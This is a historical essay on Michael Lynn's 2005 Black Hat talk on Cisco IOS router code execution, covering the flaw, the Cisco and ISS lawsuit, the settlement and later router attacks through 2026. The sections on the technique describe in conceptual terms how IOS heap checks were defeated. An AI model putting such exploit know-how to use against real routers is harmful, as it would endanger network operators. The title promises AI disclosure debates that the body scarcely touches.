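# Michael Lynn's 2005 Cisco router disclosure and its use in arguments over disclosing dangerous AI findings

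## What Lynn found in Cisco's routers, January to June 2005

On July 27, 2005, the security researcher Michael Lynn took control of a Cisco router during a talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. He had resigned from Internet Security Systems (ISS) to give the talk, which Cisco and ISS had tried to stop. The two companies sued him and the conference the same day. People still bring up the case when they argue over publishing dangerous technical findings, recently including findings about AI systems and findings made by them.

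### Routers, and the dispute over publishing flaws

A router passes data between networks and chooses the path that each packet takes. Cisco made most of the routers in the backbone of the internet and in many company networks, according to a Wired News report on the talk, *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper* (Zetter, 2005). This fits sales figures from the research firm Dittberner Associates, which put Cisco's share of the router market among network operators at 55.6 percent in the second quarter of 2005 (Glanzer, *Switches, Routers Equipment Market Put at $1.68 Billion in Q2*). Most of Cisco's routers ran the same software, the Internetwork Operating System (IOS, unrelated to Apple's iOS).

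ISS, based in Atlanta, sold products that protect networks against attack. When IBM agreed to buy it in 2006 for about $1.3 billion, ISS had some 11,000 customers, among them 15 of the largest national governments and 17 of the biggest banks, according to Route Fifty's *IBM to pay $1.3B for security provider* (2006). Black Hat, which Jeff Moss founded in 1997, is an annual conference where researchers present new attacks to corporate security staff, government agencies and hackers.

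By 2005, people in computer security had been arguing for years about how to handle a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. The older practice was to tell the vendor privately and wait. CERT, a clearinghouse founded in 1988 for such reports, published only once a fix existed. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, blamed this practice for leaving flaws unfixed for years, because vendors faced no deadline and some threatened the people who found them. Frustration with this arrangement led to full disclosure, which means publishing the details to everyone whether or not the vendor agrees.

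Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a graph over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps when somebody writes an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw, because people without skill can then attack too. It falls after the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, since many users do not install patches. The aim is to keep the area under the curve small. Believers in secrecy try to do that by limiting who knows about the flaw, while believers in full disclosure try to make the vendor patch it sooner.

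A month before Schneier's essay, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, had argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He listed five recent worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and pointed out that they all used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some even reused the published code. Publication hadn't frightened users into patching either, though some of the fixes had been available for as much as a year. Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor first, work with it on the patch, and then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how to prevent it. In 2005 most people called this "responsible disclosure". Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the loaded word "responsible" with "coordinated", because the company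 hoped to get past what it called an endless debate.

The two camps disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Schneier, too, favored giving the vendor a few weeks' warning and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would do serious harm. The internet's routers arguably belong in the same class. Whether his exception applies to Lynn's disclosure therefore depends largely on what exactly Lynn had found and whether a fix existed.

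### From a crash to control

A running program keeps much of its working data in adjacent blocks in an area of memory called the heap. In a heap overflow, the program writes more data into a block than it can hold, and the excess overwrites data in the next block. An attacker who controls the excess may be able to make the machine run their own instructions. This is called code execution, and it amounts to taking over the machine.

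IOS had a process named Check Heaps that made it hard to use an overflow to run code. It constantly inspected the heap for damage and restarted the router when it found any. Cisco (2005) explained in an advisory that November that, in many cases, an overflow would only corrupt memory and trigger this restart. The attacker could repeatedly knock the router out for a while but could not run code on it. The official abstract for the talk, *Cisco IOS Security Architecture* (Lynn, 2005), described IOS as "perceived as impervious" to code execution from overflows.

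Lynn found a way to prevent the restart. IOS would not begin a crash procedure if one was already under way, and Lynn could make a router falsely register that it was already crashing. According to *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* (Loeb, 2005), the shutdown sequence then never started. *Owning IOS at Black Hat 2005* (SmallNetBuilder, 2005) reports that the corrupted router kept running for some minutes, during which an attacker could run code. Cisco later confirmed that a suitable heap overflow could lead to code execution without an immediate crash.

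Lynn's attack took less than a minute on stage. Zetter reported that he ran it against his own router and hid the steps from the audience. A takeover can be harder for a router's owner to notice than a crash, because the router can keep working while the intruder reads its traffic and blocks or alters messages.

Specialists had reason to know that IOS flaws could do more than cause crashes, contrary to common belief. FX, a researcher from the German group Phenoelit, had presented work on running code in IOS at Black Hat in 2002. He wrote in *ISS vs. Cisco* (2005) that Lynn had built on that work, although Lynn's code was entirely different. In *No sellout* (2005), a mailing-list post about the talk, I)ruid reported that Lynn acknowledged the debt and gave FX's research its own slide. I)ruid also credited Lynn with explaining the difficult parts that FX had passed over. Two weeks after the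 talk, the chief technology officer of ISS wrote to ask FX for his IOS code, and FX replied that it had been on the web since 2002. ISS had spent half a year on the subject, apparently without looking at all the public work.

Much of the confusion that followed came from conflating Lynn's technique for getting past Check Heaps with the particular flaw on which he demonstrated it. The technique needs an overflow to exploit, but it would also work on the next suitable one that anyone discovered. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, Cisco maintained that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability, only ways to exploit known ones further. Brett (2005), writing on a mailing list for network operators the day after the talk, saw that the distinction between technique and flaw made Cisco's position accurate as far as it went. But it left out the part that mattered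 to customers. In *More Cisco/Blackhat* (2005), the volunteers who track attacks for the SANS training institute's Internet Storm Center found nothing fundamentally new in the talk, but they warned that some flaws everyone had classified as crash-only might now let an attacker run code, and they advised patching.

The demonstration flaw lay in the way IOS handled packets of IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing protocol. It was a narrow one. Cisco (2005) set out its limits in an advisory two days after the talk:

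- The router had to have IPv6 switched on. Support for the protocol was not enough, although certain releases for two of the larger router series switched it on automatically in some configurations.
- The attacker had to send the packet from the local network segment, that is, from a machine or router on the same link. From even one hop further away the attack did not work.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco IOS vulnerable to DoS or arbitrary code execution* (2005) gives the same limits, but most of the center's information came from Cisco, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, Loeb also reported that the attacker needed a direct connection, and nobody seems to have shown otherwise. The center later described the general weakness separately in *Cisco IOS heap integrity checks are insufficient* (2005).

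Lynn told the audience that Cisco had patched the IPv6 flaw in April and no longer offered the flawed version for download. SmallNetBuilder questioned whether the April release fixed the flaw or only changed the memory layout so that Lynn's code missed its target. A real fix is more likely, since Cisco's advisory gives the flaw its own bug number and lists each corrected release.

### The work at ISS

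Most of what is public about the preceding months comes from an interview with Lynn, *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005), published on August 1, days after the lawsuit. It gives only Lynn's account, and the quotations in it are from memory.

On January 26, Cisco announced a different IPv6 flaw. Its announcement, *Multiple Crafted IPv6 Packets Cause Reload* (2005), describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely by sending several packets, and the only result it lists is a restart. ISS wanted to protect its own customers and asked Cisco for details. Cisco declined to give any, Lynn said, so ISS managers asked him to reverse engineer IOS, which means working out how the program functions from the machine code that customers receive. Lynn worked through the night, and ISS published its advice the next day.

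That night Lynn found something worse than Cisco had described. ISS called Cisco to say that it was not certain the two companies were looking at the same bug, but that the one it had found would let an attacker take control. According to Lynn, Cisco replied that ISS was lying and that it was "impossible to execute shell code on Cisco IOS" (shell code is the small program an attacker uses to take over a machine). The managers at ISS were annoyed and made IOS Lynn's new research project, to try to prove Cisco wrong.

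Lynn also said that Cisco had found the flaw about two weeks before he did. If so, two teams found the same bug independently, which lends some support to Schneier's argument that the person who reports a flaw is often not the only one who knows about it.

Relations improved for a time. Cisco took no part in the reverse engineering, but Lynn said it helped find and confirm vulnerabilities. When ISS reported that it had a working attack, Cisco again did not believe it, so ISS invited Cisco, a competitor, into its offices to watch, which Lynn called unheard of at ISS. On June 14 Mike Caudill of Cisco came to Atlanta with an engineer who introduced himself as an IOS architect. Lynn recalled that the engineer's jaw "hit the ground". He thought Cisco had probably seen the slides for the Black Hat talk on the same day. Cisco's November advisory supports Lynn's technical claim, since it states that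 the demonstration achieved remote code execution.

Lynn's account of what went on inside ISS has no such support, and it is the part least flattering to the company. He said that managers wanted to give the full working exploit to all the company's sales engineers and to its penetration testers, whom clients hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Cisco had not yet disclosed the flaw publicly, so the testers could not have told clients how to protect themselves. Lynn believed the real motive was to embarrass Cisco. He said that when he objected that the exploit would leak, one colleague answered that this was Cisco's problem, and another said it could be Cisco's Witty worm. The Witty worm had struck ISS's own products the year before and infected more than 12,000 machines in about an hour.

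Lynn refused and resigned on the spot, about a month before the interview, so in late June or early July. ISS persuaded him to stay by giving him control over who could see the exploit. If the story is accurate, Lynn nearly left ISS because it wanted to share the exploit too widely, a few weeks before ISS and Cisco sued him for saying too much.

### The worm that Lynn expected

Lynn spoke in 2005 because of a danger he foresaw. Code that attacks IOS needs the memory addresses of certain functions, and at the time those addresses changed with every build of the software. An exploit written for one version would fail on another. A worm meant to spread through the internet's routers would have had to carry the addresses for every version it might encounter. I)ruid reported from the talk that this would have made the worm so large that defenders could probably catch it before it finished copying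 itself.

Cisco was testing a new version of IOS that would remove this obstacle. Lynn told Zetter that the new version had a better architecture but would be less secure, because a single small worm could work on every router that ran it. Cisco wanted him to wait until the following year, when the new version would be ready for customers. Lynn disagreed because he thought people should be warned before they installed it. He also felt urgency because thieves had recently stolen the IOS source code for the second time, and he asked the audience why anyone would steal it if not to attack routers.

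After an ordinary worm, a vendor sends out patches over the internet. A worm that disabled routers would cut off the connections needed to deliver them. Lynn believed that an attacker could also damage a router's hardware so that it never restarted.

The flaw Lynn showed could not have caused any of this. The forecast depended on a new overflow that an attacker could reach remotely, and on the new version of IOS being in wide use. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, one subscriber suggested that a worm might still spread from one router to the next, since the wire between two routers is itself a local segment. Another replied, in *Cisco IOS Shellcode Presentation* (Jason, 2005), that neighboring routers are rarely the same model with the same software, and thought a widespread outage unlikely. Lynn said he had wanted to frighten people a little so that they would act, but that the situation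 was "not as bad as you probably think it is".

Lynn wanted operators of Cisco routers to patch them, but they seldom did. He said operators believed that nothing ever went wrong with routers, so nobody installed an update unless a bug was crashing the machine. Operators also had sound reasons to hesitate. SmallNetBuilder noted that a new release could disrupt a stable network and that careful administrators tested it at length first. Cisco's advisories told customers to make sure that each device had enough memory for the new software and that the software would still support their existing hardware and settings.

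An operator in that position weighs the trouble of an upgrade against the harm the flaw could do, so the decision depends on whether an attacker can only restart the router or can take it over. Even Culp had listed the extent of the possible damage among the things to publish. Lynn said that Cisco had not told its customers how serious the problem was. Cisco had fixed the IPv6 flaw in April but did not publish an advisory on it until July 29.

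## The attempt to stop the talk and the settlement

### Three weeks of negotiation

Lynn told Zetter that ISS submitted the talk to Black Hat and asked whether he would like to give it. Moss (2005), in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, wrote that the talk passed ISS's internal marketing review three times. Cisco had watched the attack work in June. Lynn said Cisco became alarmed only when the talk appeared on the conference's website, and then called ISS to ask whether the company was serious.

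Lemos (2005), in *Cisco, ISS file suit against rogue researcher*, reported three weeks of intense discussions among the two companies, Lynn and the conference. At one point Cisco wanted to speak briefly alongside Lynn, and he agreed as long as it did not call him a liar. But Cisco also asked him to wait a year, and ISS told him it would fire him unless he removed every mention of reverse engineering or cancelled the talk. About a week earlier, he said, the chief executive of ISS had invited him out for a beer and praised the talk.

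Lynn asked his managers whether Cisco was threatening them. They said no, and he concluded that the two companies were trading favors. *Revelation of Cisco flaw stirs up a storm* (Evers, 2005) reports a different reason from ISS's chief technology officer, Chris Rouland, who said the research "wasn't ready yet" and that ISS needed Cisco's help to determine its full impact. That is plausible, since the technique might turn other flaws that only crash a router into ways to take control of it, but it doesn't explain why ISS waited until two days before the talk to withdraw it.

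On Monday, July 25, ISS withdrew the talk. Rouland said that the research team, including Lynn, had made the decision, but a source close to Black Hat told Evers that it was Cisco that wanted to cancel. The same day, Cisco threatened to sue unless the conference removed the slides from the printed proceedings, a bound book of about 1,000 pages, according to CIO's *Furor over Cisco IOS router exploit erupts at Black Hat*. Moss gave in. He later wrote that he could not properly evaluate the companies' legal claims while running the largest Black Hat conference to date.

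Workers then spent eight hours tearing the pages out by hand. Most reports say they were Cisco employees, though Lynn's lawyer heard that they were temporary workers sent by Cisco. Lemos puts the number of pages at ten, CIO at 15, and a press report quoted by Schneier at 20. Later retellings go as high as 30. Ten double-sided sheets would make 20 pages, which may explain part of the difference. According to the report Schneier quoted, Cisco also ordered the destruction of 2,000 CDs containing the presentation. Rumors went around the conference that the Department of Homeland Security had pressed for the cancellation, but Cisco and ISS said the department had played no part in their decision.

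### The talk and the lawsuit

Lynn resigned on the morning of Wednesday, July 27, less than two hours before he went on stage. (Zetter first reported that he quit on Tuesday, but she later wrote that it was Wednesday, as did Rouland.) He had told ISS and the organizers that he would comply. At a press conference the day after the talk, he admitted that he had deceived them, according to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005). Moss said that Lynn had promised him a backup presentation only the day before.

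Lynn began with the backup talk, on the security of internet telephony, and the audience booed. When he asked who wanted to hear about Cisco, they cheered. He told them that Cisco and ISS were about to sue him, and he finished by showing his résumé and asking for a job.

Lynn outlined an eight-step process for compromising a router and showed short pieces of Cisco's machine code, but he did not release the exploit. Jennifer Granick, who ran Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and became Lynn's lawyer that evening, says in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that he included only enough to show that he knew his subject and could do what he claimed. Granick, who describes herself as "clearly partisan", wrote that Lynn told her Cisco employees who had vetted the material could not build an exploit from it. She added that other researchers who saw the talk agreed that considerable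 work remained. Zetter, who was not working for either side, likewise reported that anyone wanting to exploit the bug would have to repeat Lynn's research. Lynn had still given skilled attackers a direction to work in and good reason to think that they would succeed.

Cisco and ISS filed suit that afternoon in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order Setting Initial Case Management Conference* (2005) confirms the date and gives the case number, C 05-03043. The companies also requested a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can impose before hearing the full case. They served the papers on Black Hat but not on Lynn, who heard of the suit from others. eWeek reported that the companies obtained the order, but this is unlikely because, by Granick's account, the hearing on it, set for 8:30 the next morning, turned into settlement talks.

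The day after the talk, Cisco defended its conduct in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005). It said it objected to Lynn and Black Hat ignoring the industry's established practices for responsible disclosure, not to Lynn finding a flaw, and it called the suit a last resort. The objection has some merit, because Lynn had misled his employer and the conference. Also, although Cisco had patched the flaw he demonstrated, it had done nothing to block the general technique, according to Lynn himself. Publishing a technique that still works is harder to defend than publishing a flaw that was fixed three months earlier. But ISS had told Cisco about the work months before the talk, which is most of what advocates of responsible disclosure ask of a finder.

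Cisco also said that it and ISS had prepared an alternative talk about the flaw Lynn identified, without Cisco's code or any pointers that might help an attacker, but the conference would not allow it. Granick understood Black Hat's position to be that the slot belonged to Lynn. He could change his subject, but Cisco could not take his place merely because the original talk was about its product.

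The extent of this offer is unclear. Granick never saw the alternative talk, and to her knowledge Lynn hadn't either. Rouland told Evers on the day of the session that it was supposed to be canceled altogether, and Network Computing reported that the companies planned to present a more developed version at a later conference. Cisco pointed out that the court's order mentions the alternative talk, but that passage records a stipulation between Cisco and ISS, so it does not show that Lynn, Black Hat or the judge agreed.

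### The legal claims

The lawsuit was based on copyright, trade secrets and a contract, and had little to do with responsible disclosure. The two companies made different claims.

ISS claimed copyright in the slides, arguing that Lynn had made them as part of his job. Granick could have answered that bullet points contain too little original expression to deserve much protection, that showing them was fair use, or that Lynn shared the copyright. Moss added that Lynn, acting for ISS, had granted Black Hat the copyright in the submitted material two months before the event. If so, ISS would have had difficulty objecting to the printed book, but the grant would have been a weaker defense for slides that Lynn changed afterward.

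Cisco's copyright claim concerned the pieces of its code in the slides. Granick accepted that Cisco probably owned the copyright in its machine code. But Lynn had used only small edited extracts to explain how he found the flaw and why it existed, and she considered this obvious fair use, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and research. Earlier rulings gave her some support, including two that Mark Rasch, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, discussed in The Register (2005). In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Atari v. Nintendo*, the courts essentially held that taking apart lawfully obtained game software to see how it worked was fair use.

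The trade secret claim drew the most attention. The computer scientist Edward Felten set out Cisco's reasoning in Princeton CITP's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret*, which he wrote after reading the complaint:

1. The machine code on Cisco's routers is a trade secret.
2. Customers accept a license in which they promise not to disassemble it, and ISS had accepted that license.
3. Somebody disassembled the code anyway, and the results went into Lynn's presentation.
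4. Lynn knew that the information came from a broken promise, so by presenting it he misused a trade secret.

The first step is doubtful. Under California's statute, a trade secret must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Lynn had worked from the machine code, which Cisco sold to essentially anyone who wanted a router. Cisco did keep secret the source code, which is the version that programmers write. Felten noted that Cisco's legal papers, including a vice president's sworn statement, repeatedly called the machine code "source code".

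Granick doubted that any court would accept the flaw itself as a trade secret, since a carmaker could then claim the same about its car's tendency to explode in a collision. Felten added that trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from exploiting a company's work, and that nobody could seriously argue a few lines of code would help Cisco's rivals build better routers.

The last step of Cisco's trade secret argument is weak too. A trade secret claim requires that someone obtained the information by "improper means", and under the statute reverse engineering "alone" does not count. Cisco therefore had to argue that reverse engineering became improper when it broke the license. Granick's best reply relied on the statute's list of improper means, which includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. Cisco's license contained a promise not to reverse engineer but imposed no such duty,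 so breaking that promise was at most a breach of contract.

A breach of contract can still be serious. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal court enforced a ban on reverse engineering in a mass-market license, so a license can prohibit what copyright law would otherwise allow. Rasch thought a court might refuse to enforce such a ban where it stopped responsible disclosure and made the public less safe, as it would with a contract against looking for safety problems in a nuclear plant. He gave no opinion on whether Lynn's disclosure was responsible. Cisco's own license also complicated the contract question, because it prohibited decompiling except where the law entitled the customer to do it.

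Another difficulty for Cisco was that ISS, the company that had accepted the license, was now its co-plaintiff. According to Felten, the complaint did not allege that Lynn had personally agreed to the license. If his work at ISS broke the license, ISS had broken it by assigning him the work. Granick considered a claim that ISS should cover any damages Lynn owed for the breach. In an earlier post, Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, Felten pointed out that ISS depended on this kind of research to protect its customers and could hardly welcome the argument that such research was illegal.

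ISS had a better chance with the remaining claim, that Lynn had broken his nondisclosure agreement. He had done the research on the company's orders and at its expense, and he presented it two days after the company withdrew its permission. Resigning on the morning of the talk probably would not have freed him, since such agreements usually still bind people after they leave. A nondisclosure agreement also creates the duty of secrecy that Cisco's license lacked, so ISS might have been able to bring its own trade secret claim.

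Granick acknowledged that Lynn might have held information he had promised ISS to keep secret. She answered that the complaint did not identify any ISS trade secret, and that Lynn had disclosed nothing belonging to ISS except what was in the presentation. This defense was weaker than the ones she had against Cisco. Plaintiffs can often amend a vague complaint, and ISS could have argued that the unpublished findings in the presentation were the secret. Lynn could have replied that ISS itself had submitted the material for publication. The outcome would have depended largely on the wording of the agreement and on whether a company can withdraw its consent so late.

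### The settlement

Granick enjoyed the legal questions and would have liked to argue them in court, but she advised settling because Lynn was mostly willing to do what the companies wanted and would otherwise have to fight a much richer opponent. "Cisco has a gazillion dollars and he is an unemployed guy," she told reporters, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute*.

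She and Andrew Valentine, the lawyer for Cisco and ISS, had outlined a settlement by 1:30 on Thursday morning. Valentine stayed up to draft the agreement, and the deal almost collapsed when she returned his draft with many changes. Just before the restraining order hearing, the lawyers told the judge by speakerphone that they might be able to settle. They negotiated until 2:30 that afternoon, and Judge Jeffrey White entered the result as a permanent injunction the same day, July 28. The companies did not sue until after Lynn's talk, so Moss must have misremembered when he later wrote that the filing came hours before the conference started.

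Messmer (2005), in *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord*, quoted parts of the order. Together with the other reports, her article gives these main terms for Lynn:

- He had to return his Cisco materials and disassembled code, and he could not use any decompiled Cisco code he still had for any purpose.
- He could not distribute the presentation or discuss its contents again, or disclose other work he had done at ISS.
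- He had to name any people or websites to which he had given the information. He said there were none.
- He could not speak again at that week's Black Hat or at DEF CON, the hacker convention that followed it. The Register describes a narrower ban, on presenting the same material there.
- He could not "unlawfully" disassemble or reverse engineer Cisco code in the future.

Black Hat agreed never to distribute the presentation or the video of it, and to hand its recordings to Cisco. In return, the companies promised to drop the case once Lynn and the conference had complied.

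The order barred Lynn from "unlawfully" reverse engineering Cisco code, so he could go on studying Cisco's products if he did it legally. Granick also insisted on a sentence stating that Lynn remained free to discuss internet security using lawfully obtained materials. eWeek reported that the order barred him from reverse engineering Cisco code at all, omitting the word "unlawfully". Rasch saw that this wording left the main question unresolved, which was whether reverse engineering for security research is legal when a license forbids it. Lynn had given up almost nothing if it is, and had promised only to obey the law if it isn't.

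The order could not settle that question because it was a stipulated injunction. The parties write the terms of such an order and the judge makes it legally binding, so anyone who breaks it risks punishment for contempt of court. White did not decide whether Lynn had infringed a copyright, misused a trade secret or broken his agreement with ISS. The case therefore gives later courts no ruling to follow, and people who call it a precedent can only mean that it is a well-known example.

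Some commentary at the time blurred the difference between a settlement and a court finding. Lee Bromberg, an intellectual property lawyer, told Messmer that Cisco must have had some basis for showing the court that Lynn was obliged not to reverse engineer, but a settlement requires no such showing. Cisco said it was "gratified with the court's actions" and in the same statement called the information illegally obtained, though no court had found that it was.

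### The FBI inquiry and the end of the case

Government officials had at first seemed pleased with Lynn. He told Zetter that after the talk a man with an impressive badge, apparently from the Air Force's investigations office, took him to a maintenance area, where a group of officials joked about having a van ready for him, then shook his hand and thanked him. He also said the federal government's computer emergency team asked him to come to Washington to help with its cybersecurity strategy.

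A few hours after the settlement on Thursday, two FBI agents arrived at the conference and asked about the presentation. Granick (2005), in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'*, says they came from the Las Vegas office at the request of the Atlanta office, in ISS's home city. She suspected that Valentine had known about the FBI's involvement, and she left him an angry voicemail. He had not known, and she apologized. Cisco's general counsel and ISS's outside lawyer told her that they had not known either.

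Zetter reported that Lynn said he had learned the FBI was investigating him over trade secrets belonging to ISS. The civil case against him also looked strongest on trade secrets. Rumors spread that agents had arrested him or raided his home, but the Las Vegas agent told Granick that there was no warrant. On August 8 Granick wrote that prosecutors had brought no charges and that she expected the inquiry to end soon. Nobody seems to have published how the inquiry ended, and no charges are known to have followed.

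On Friday, Cisco's general counsel told Granick that the presentation was still on Black Hat's web server, in breach of the day-old order, and that she should prepare for a possible contempt hearing. Black Hat's lawyer persuaded the companies that leaving it online was an accident.

Cisco and ISS dismissed the suit against Black Hat only after they had collected and wiped all the conference's copies of Lynn's material. Moss announced this on November 9, three weeks before the first scheduled case management conference, and said Lynn's civil case was over too. The injunction still applied to Black Hat, but Moss wrote that he could not have violated it even if he tried, because Black Hat had no copies left.

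## What followed for routers and for researchers, 2005 to 2026

### The slides and the two advisories

The injunction bound only Lynn and Black Hat, and other people already had the slides. Within days, more than half a dozen websites carried copies, according to LinuxSecurity (2005). Schneier's *More Lynn/Cisco Information* (2005) linked to 15 copies on August 3. Lawyers for ISS sent letters demanding that the sites remove the slides. Some did, but new copies appeared elsewhere.

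The copies probably contained more than Lynn's audience saw, because they were most likely the earlier version of the slides, which Cisco had paid people to tear out of the book. Schneier noticed that the copies carried the ISS logo, which the slides on stage did not, and that Lynn had blacked out the critical code for the talk. Moss said in an interview that November that the printed slides were more detailed than the ones Lynn planned to show.

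Cisco published its advisory on the IPv6 flaw on July 29. The day before, it had explained that it normally waits until customers can work out whether they are at risk, and that it was issuing this notice to clear up confusion Lynn had caused. By Cisco's account, then, Lynn's talk determined when customers learned of the flaw. Cisco seems to have prepared the advisory in a hurry. It revised the advisory eight times by August 11, and did not add IOS XR, a separate operating system for some of its routers, to the list of affected products until the second day (Cisco, 2005).

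Cisco's second response, on November 2, addressed the technique by adding checks to IOS that make it harder to turn a heap overflow into code execution. Cisco attributed the change to research that followed Lynn's demonstration. Every product running IOS needed the upgrade because no configuration change gave equivalent protection. Cisco knew of no malicious use and said only that the checks should reduce the risk.

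These advisories seem to conflict with Cisco's statement on the day of the talk that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability. In the July advisory, Cisco wrote that the IPv6 flaw "was disclosed on July 27, 2005 at the Black Hat security conference". Both statements can be true if "new" means new to Cisco, which had fixed the flaw in April. MCPmag's *Security Watch* (2005) explained that Lynn's technique was a new way to exploit known flaws. Cisco could therefore decline to call the technique a vulnerability and still have good reason to change IOS in response.

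It is harder to establish how many operators patched their routers because of the talk. Moss claimed in November that operators had patched thousands of routers since July and would not have done so otherwise. He gave no source for the number, and his conference had been a defendant in the lawsuit until shortly before. *Black Hat Organizer Unbowed* (Zetter, 2005) gives some support for the idea that the talk prompted patching. It describes a dark conference room lit by cell phones as audience members told their IT departments to patch immediately. Moss added that one upgrade also fixed all the older bugs those departments had ignored.

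In the comments under Schneier's August post, Pat Cahalan divided router owners into people who always upgrade, people who upgrade when they think it necessary, and people who wait until something breaks. The talk could only have changed what the middle group did. Another commenter, H. Carvey, doubted that many administrators had even heard of Black Hat. The talk almost certainly led some owners to patch their routers, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

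### The verdicts of 2005

In *Thanks, Mike Lynn*, Ward (2005), an editor at Redmond magazine, admired Lynn's courage but thought he had shown hackers what to attack. Ward quoted a Washington Post reporter who had heard from a DEF CON attendee that an international group was working around the clock on an exploit. He argued that most of these people would never have known about the weakness without the talk. He favored announcing vulnerabilities when researchers and vendors work together, and he acknowledged that Cisco might have ignored Lynn. He seems not to have known that Cisco had watched the attack in June and had already patched the flaw. That weakens his complaint about Lynn's conduct, but his main worry was what attackers would learn from the talk.

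Schneier expected the same exploit and blamed Cisco and ISS for it. He wrote that the talk would have been one obscure presentation among many if they had let Lynn speak. In his view, they made it the biggest story of the conference by trying to stop it, and gave hackers a reason to write the exploit out of spite. A news summary on LinuxSecurity supports him on the motive. It describes researchers at the two Las Vegas conferences gathering whatever they could about Lynn's methods, and one said it would not take them six months to work out what he had done.

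Schneier also argued more broadly, in his first post on the case, that customers need to know about flaws to choose between products, and that vendors who can suppress that information have no incentive to improve. He conceded in the comments that Lynn might have acted irresponsibly at first, but he thought free speech mattered more than a flaw in a Cisco product once Cisco tried to silence Lynn. He did not mention the exception he had made in 2001 for critical systems that nobody could easily fix.

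Cisco said that the way Lynn chose to spread the information did not help protect the internet. Some people with no stake in the case were also unimpressed by the company's behavior. Held (2006) judged in *What was Cisco thinking?*, a column in a network management journal, that Cisco had probably acted against its customers' interests.

### What attackers did

Ward and Schneier both expected an exploit soon. If anyone wrote one in those months, it stayed private. Almost two years after the talk, Smith wrote in *Cisco IOS Exploitation Techniques* that people still knew very little about the attack. Smith was introducing a paper by the security firm IRM, which had set out to analyze it.

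Public research then picked up. Cui, Kataria and Stolfo listed the main steps in *Killing the Myth of Cisco IOS Diversity*. In 2007, Uppal released code for controlling a compromised IOS device, and Davis published a working exploit for the file transfer server in IOS. Muniz followed in 2008 with a rootkit, a program that keeps an intruder in control of a machine and hides the fact. At the end of that year, Felix Lindner, known as FX, presented a more reliable way to run code, though Fendley noted in *Cisco IOS Exploitation Technique and Defense In Depth* (2009) that it worked on only a small set of Cisco models. Lynn's talk appears in the list between FX's 2003 work and the 2007 releases, but the order doesn't show who learned from whom.

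Criminals and spies were slower to take an interest. Lindner (2009), in *Cisco IOS Router Exploitation*, wrote that the security community had recorded no notable incident involving a targeted exploit against an IOS vulnerability. His company ran a free service that checked routers for signs of compromise, and the attackers it saw mostly relied on configuration mistakes and simple flaws such as a faulty login check. In his slides for the same talk, *Router Exploitation*, Lindner (2009) argued that successful attacks were unlikely to have gone unnoticed because the routers break so easily. But he called his data limited, and such a service might miss a careful intelligence agency.

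His explanation for the lack of exploits also helps explain why Lynn's worm never came:

- Cisco published only 14 IOS vulnerabilities in 2008, and most of them did not involve corrupted memory at all.
- Well-run networks exposed few of a router's services to the internet.
- A failed attack restarted the router, and operators of important networks watched for restarts day and night.
- Cisco offered 272,722 different builds of IOS with basic routing, and the memory layout varied among them.

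Lynn had expected a new version of IOS to give attackers one uniform target, but four years later routers still ran many different versions. Cui and colleagues later demonstrated attack code that worked on all known versions, and wrote that router worms had become possible. They had deliberately introduced a flaw into the routers they tested it on, so a real worm would still have needed a suitable flaw reachable over the internet. Nobody has reported a worm of the kind Lynn described.

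Lynn's defenders could argue that the worm never came because people acted on his warning, and that may be partly true, since Cisco did strengthen IOS. But most of the obstacles on Lindner's list existed before Lynn spoke. Lindner didn't expect them to last. He believed attackers would eventually use memory flaws to break into network equipment on a large scale, so he argued that researchers must study such attacks and publish their findings so defenders can prepare.

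Serious attacks on Cisco routers did follow, mostly by methods other than Lynn's. Hau, Lee and Homan (2015), in *SYNful Knock*, confirmed at least 14 routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India on which intruders had installed modified firmware. Until then, most people had thought such implants were theoretical. Cisco worked with the investigators and found that the intruders had not exploited any vulnerability, but had needed an administrator's password or physical access to the router.

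A year later, *Big Security Bug Affects Hundreds Of Thousands Of Cisco Devices* (Vanian, 2016) described a flaw that hackers could exploit with tools linked to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. The flaw let an attacker read parts of a device's memory, which can hold passwords and keys, but not run code on the device. If the tools were the NSA's, at least one government had been doing its own research on Cisco equipment and did not need conference talks to find flaws.

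In April 2023, British and American agencies reported the attack closest to what Lynn had shown. They said Russian military intelligence had used an overflow in IOS in 2021 to install malware on routers, including those of about 250 victims in Ukraine. Cisco had released a patch in 2017. In October 2023, attackers took over tens of thousands of devices running IOS XE, a successor to IOS, through a flaw in its web interface that let them create administrator accounts. These devices did not spread the infection to others as a worm would.

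Routers remained a target in 2026. In July, the United States and its allies warned that Russian hackers were attacking poorly configured network devices around the world (Fadilpašić, 2026, *US and security allies warn Russian attacks on critical infrastructure are ramping*). In September, *China-Linked Hackers Turn Cisco Routers Into Covert Network Gateways* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a group called Fire Ant that had compromised routers running IOS XR and used them as hidden paths into other networks. In November 2005, Cisco had listed IOS XR as unaffected by the weakness in heap checking.

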